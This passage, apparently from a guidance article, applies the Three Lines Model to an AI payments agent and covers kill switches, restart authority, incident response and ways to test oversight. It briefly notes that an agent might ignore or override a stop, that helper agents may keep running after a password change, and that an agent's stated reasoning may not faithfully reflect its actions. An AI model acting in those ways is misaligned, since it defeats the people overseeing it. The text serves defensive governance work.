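The auditor is more independent but should not have the power to stop or restart the agent. In the older edition, the IIA said that internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines*, reports that the new version keeps this rule. If the audit firm approved a restart in May, it could not give an independent opinion in June on whether the restart was wise. Under the older edition, the board would have brought in another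 qualified party to give that opinion. The power to halt the agent therefore fits best in the second line, and an auditor who discovers a theft in progress should phone the reviewer at once.

Marks thinks the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that production supervisors might qualify, and he asks which board decision the model would change. His criticism is fair. The older edition let companies blend the first two lines, so the finance manager could have reviewed her own agent and still followed the model. According to Mims, second-line staff should now keep "sufficient organizational separation" from the first line, but that phrase can be read many ways. For an agent, it is more useful to ask who can change a check without anyone else's consent.

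### An AI reviewer that the owner configures

Suppose the finance manager adds a second AI model to review the agent's payments. She chooses the model, writes its instructions, decides what counts as suspicious and can switch it off. The AI reviewer is therefore a control that management designs and operates, so it belongs to the first line. It may catch many errors, but it provides no check on her if she wants fewer payments held.

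The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), classifies such reviewers similarly in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms that build their own AI tools. The guidance recommends having one model review another's work and lists this under system design, separately from the certification of a tool and the human review of its output.

The company could move the AI reviewer into the second line by giving the human reviewer control of its settings. The finance manager could propose changes, but the human reviewer would decide on them, and the log would record each one. The same applies to the gate's rules, because the finance manager also controls the gate if she can raise the £5,000 limit on her own.

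### Roles at three levels of risk

Few companies can have a person check everything an agent does, so they have to choose what to check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a software company, did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not work on the remaining 10%. The case study reports cost savings but no error rates, so it shows that the method is workable but not how safe it is.

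The furniture company can ask the same questions. Suppose it makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 900 are small repeat payments and 100 are larger, and five suppliers change banks each month. Checking every payment for ten minutes would take 167 hours, more than one person works in a month. Checking only the larger payments, and spending twenty minutes on each change of bank details, would take about 18 hours.

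Changes of bank details need the strictest treatment, and the agent should only pass on requests for them. A change moves no money itself, but the gate lets small payments through without asking anyone if the account has not changed recently. Once a false change has gone through and some time has passed, those payments will go to the thief. If the timber supplier invoices £4,200 every week and complains about non-payment after a month, the company will have lost £16,800.

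| | Small repeat payments | Large payments | Changes to bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the tests | The reviewer, after hearing from the finance manager | The reviewer tests the agent; the auditor tests the reviewer | The auditor, using fake requests |
| Approves | The gate, by fixed rules | The reviewer | A clerk who rings the supplier, and then the reviewer |
| May stop | The gate or anyone in the office | The gate or anyone in the office | Anyone in the office |
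| May restart | The reviewer, or the operations director after a company-wide stop | The operations director | The operations director |
| Reviews afterwards | The auditor, from a random sample | The auditor, from a larger sample | The auditor, for every change |

The finance manager can stop the agent but cannot approve its payments or restart it. The company lets many people stop the agent because a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay, whereas a mistaken restart can repeat the original loss.

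The £5,000 limit should apply to each supplier's total for the week. Otherwise the agent could get a £12,000 invoice past the reviewer by paying it in three parts.

IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, so some readers would object to letting any payment through without it. Elsewhere, though, the framework describes an arrangement where only payments above a set amount need approval. Automatic approval is easier to defend when the company has dealt with the supplier for years and the supplier will probably refund a duplicate payment.

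### One stop, from alarm to restart

Suppose the company allows at most £10,000 an hour in payments to suppliers whose account numbers changed this month. If the gate finds that £11,400 has gone to three such suppliers within an hour, it alerts the reviewer, the operations director and the finance manager, and holds all further payments without waiting for them to reply.

At 10:06 the reviewer presses a switch that disables the agent's logins to the email and accounts systems, along with the separate login that sends payments to the bank. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), recommends a switch like this, placed outside the AI's reasoning so that the AI cannot ignore or override it. The switch should also close open sessions and disable any helper agents, since both may keep working after a password change.

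The switch should do nothing else. In many systems, a person who can disable a login can also create one, and a reviewer with that power could give himself access to the bank.

Disabling the logins does not affect payments that the bank has already received. A clerk therefore compares the log with the bank's own records and sorts the morning's payments:

- If nobody has approved a payment, it stays in the queue.
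- If the gate or the reviewer has approved a payment but the bank has not received it, the reviewer cancels the approval so that the agent cannot use it after a restart.
- If the company sent a payment but has no receipt, the clerk asks the bank what happened before anyone sends it again.
- If a payment went to one of the three changed accounts, the clerk asks the bank to recall it and rings the supplier.

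Other suppliers still need to be paid, so the clerk can prepare urgent payments by hand and the reviewer can approve them as usual. Without that option, the pressure to restart the agent would keep growing, whether or not anyone had found the fault.

Before anyone attempts a repair, the IT manager copies the evidence to storage that neither the agent nor the finance manager can change. She needs the log, the emails, the agent's instructions, the gate's rules and the version of the model. Meanwhile, she leaves the agent's computer running, because switching it off could erase what is in its memory. She can also save the agent's written reasoning, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did, so the records of what its tools did are better evidence.

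In this example the agent did its job. Three forged emails requested changes to suppliers' bank details, and the agent passed the requests on. The clerk rang to check, but used the phone numbers in the emails. The reviewer then approved the changes because the forms were marked "supplier called", so both people's approvals relied on phone numbers supplied by the thief.

The repaired form takes the phone number from the supplier's contract, and the reviewer must see a record of the call. Someone who did not design the form then tests it with another forged request, using a dummy in place of the bank.

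The reviewer should not approve the restart, because he would be judging the repair of his own mistake. The finance manager should not approve it either, though she can explain what the delay is costing. The operations director reads a one-page account of the cause, the repair and the test, and lets the agent resume with new logins and a limit of £2,000 a day for the first week. If nobody had found the cause, he could have let the agent draft payments while people continued to send them.

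### Who may stop and restart, according to the guidance

ICAEW, the FRC and IMDA all want people to be able to stop an agent, but they assign the job to different people or don't specify who should do it.

ICAEW wants one named person to answer for an agent's monitoring, access and safeguards, and for all its actions and their outcomes. This makes responsibility clear, but if the furniture company named the finance manager, she would control the checks on her own agent. The Three Lines Model is meant to help boards avoid relying on checks like these. ICAEW's article does not specify who operates the kill switch or who approves a restart.

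IMDA suggests that the product team should build the agent, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and that a cybersecurity team should try to break it and respond to incidents. The framework also calls for procedures to take a malfunctioning agent offline, but its list of each team's responsibilities leaves out who may order or reverse this. One of its case studies, on PwC Singapore, comes closer to the three lines. A technology risk team there advises on the controls for a system that drafts internal reports, and the staff who use the drafts must approve them. The team that built the system also monitors it.

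The FRC describes control points at which a person decides whether an agent continues or stops. Each decision covers a single run, and the person may well be the auditor using the tool. The FRC also suggests that a firm may recertify a tool after performance problems, which is the closest any of the three comes to a rule for restarts. But it leaves this to the firm's judgement, and its chapters on risks and mitigations do not specify who could withdraw a tool across the whole firm. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator, so some gaps are understandable.

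NIST lets each organisation choose which duties to separate, and its versions of the controls for AI agents are still only proposals, so a company has to write its own rule for restarting an agent. It can start from the principle that the person who answers for the agent's results should not also decide whether the agent is safe to resume.

### Measuring whether the separation works

A company's role table can differ from what people do. For example, the finance manager might restart the agent whenever she likes, even though the table doesn't give her that authority. The company can use four measures to find such differences.

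One measure is the time from alarm to stop. In the example, the gate held payments at once, and the reviewer disabled the logins four minutes later. The company should report its slowest stop as well as the average, because nine stops of two minutes and one of three hours average about 20 minutes. It should also record how long the problem lasted before the alarm, because in the example that was 52 minutes, much longer than the four minutes it took to respond.

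The share of stops upheld shows whether the reviewer is holding the right payments. If it is low, the staff who handle held payments will stop taking the stops seriously. A very high share is not necessarily good, because a reviewer can reach 100% by stopping only the most obvious errors. Someone other than the reviewer and the finance manager should decide which stops were right.

IMDA suggests watching how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rate or a short time may mean that they are approving without checking. Neither figure is enough by itself. If 2 of 100 large payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects two at random both have a 2% rejection rate. Response times can also mislead, since the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them took their time and still missed defects. The company can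 tell a good reviewer from a careless one more reliably by planting errors.

The number of restarts without a known cause should be close to zero. Once managers track it, though, people may write "human error" as the cause to keep the number low. The auditor can guard against this by accepting a cause only if someone has reproduced the fault and shown that the repair prevents it.

Drills test whether the stop works. The auditor could trigger an alarm without warning on a Friday evening, or while the reviewer is on holiday, and then check whether any login still works and whether the clerk can pay an urgent invoice by hand. Even one failed drill gives the company something definite to fix, but a few successes are weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If ten drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, and a company that holds one drill a quarter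 needs two and a half years to complete ten.

### Companies too small to separate the roles

A workshop with an owner and a part-time bookkeeper has too few people to fill every role in the table. Almost its only option is to follow ICAEW's advice and put one named person in charge, and that person will be the owner. The workshop can still limit what the owner and the agent are able to do.

The simplest substitute for a reviewer is a spending limit that the bank enforces. If the limit is £1,000 a day and the owner checks the account every Friday, an agent that goes wrong can lose at most £5,000 in a five-day working week. The limit works best if an increase takes effect only the next day, so that nobody can raise it in a hurry to meet a forged demand.

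Delaying payments gives a busy owner time to notice a mistake. The agent could schedule each payment two days ahead, and the bank could text the owner a list of scheduled payments every evening. She could spot an unfamiliar supplier in a minute and cancel the payment before the money left. Most suppliers will accept a two-day delay if the workshop plans for it. But the delay is useless if she stops reading the texts, so the list should be short, perhaps only payments to new accounts and the day's largest payments.

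Surprise checks can replace some of the auditor's work. Once a month the owner could pick a few payments at random and ring those suppliers, using phone numbers from old contracts. Neither the bookkeeper nor the agent should know which payments she will pick.

The owner also needs someone to check her decisions. An outside accountant could spend half a day each quarter comparing the bank's records with the invoices and testing whether the owner can cut off the agent's access. If the accountant set up the agent, the workshop should hire someone else for this, or swap reviews with another small firm.
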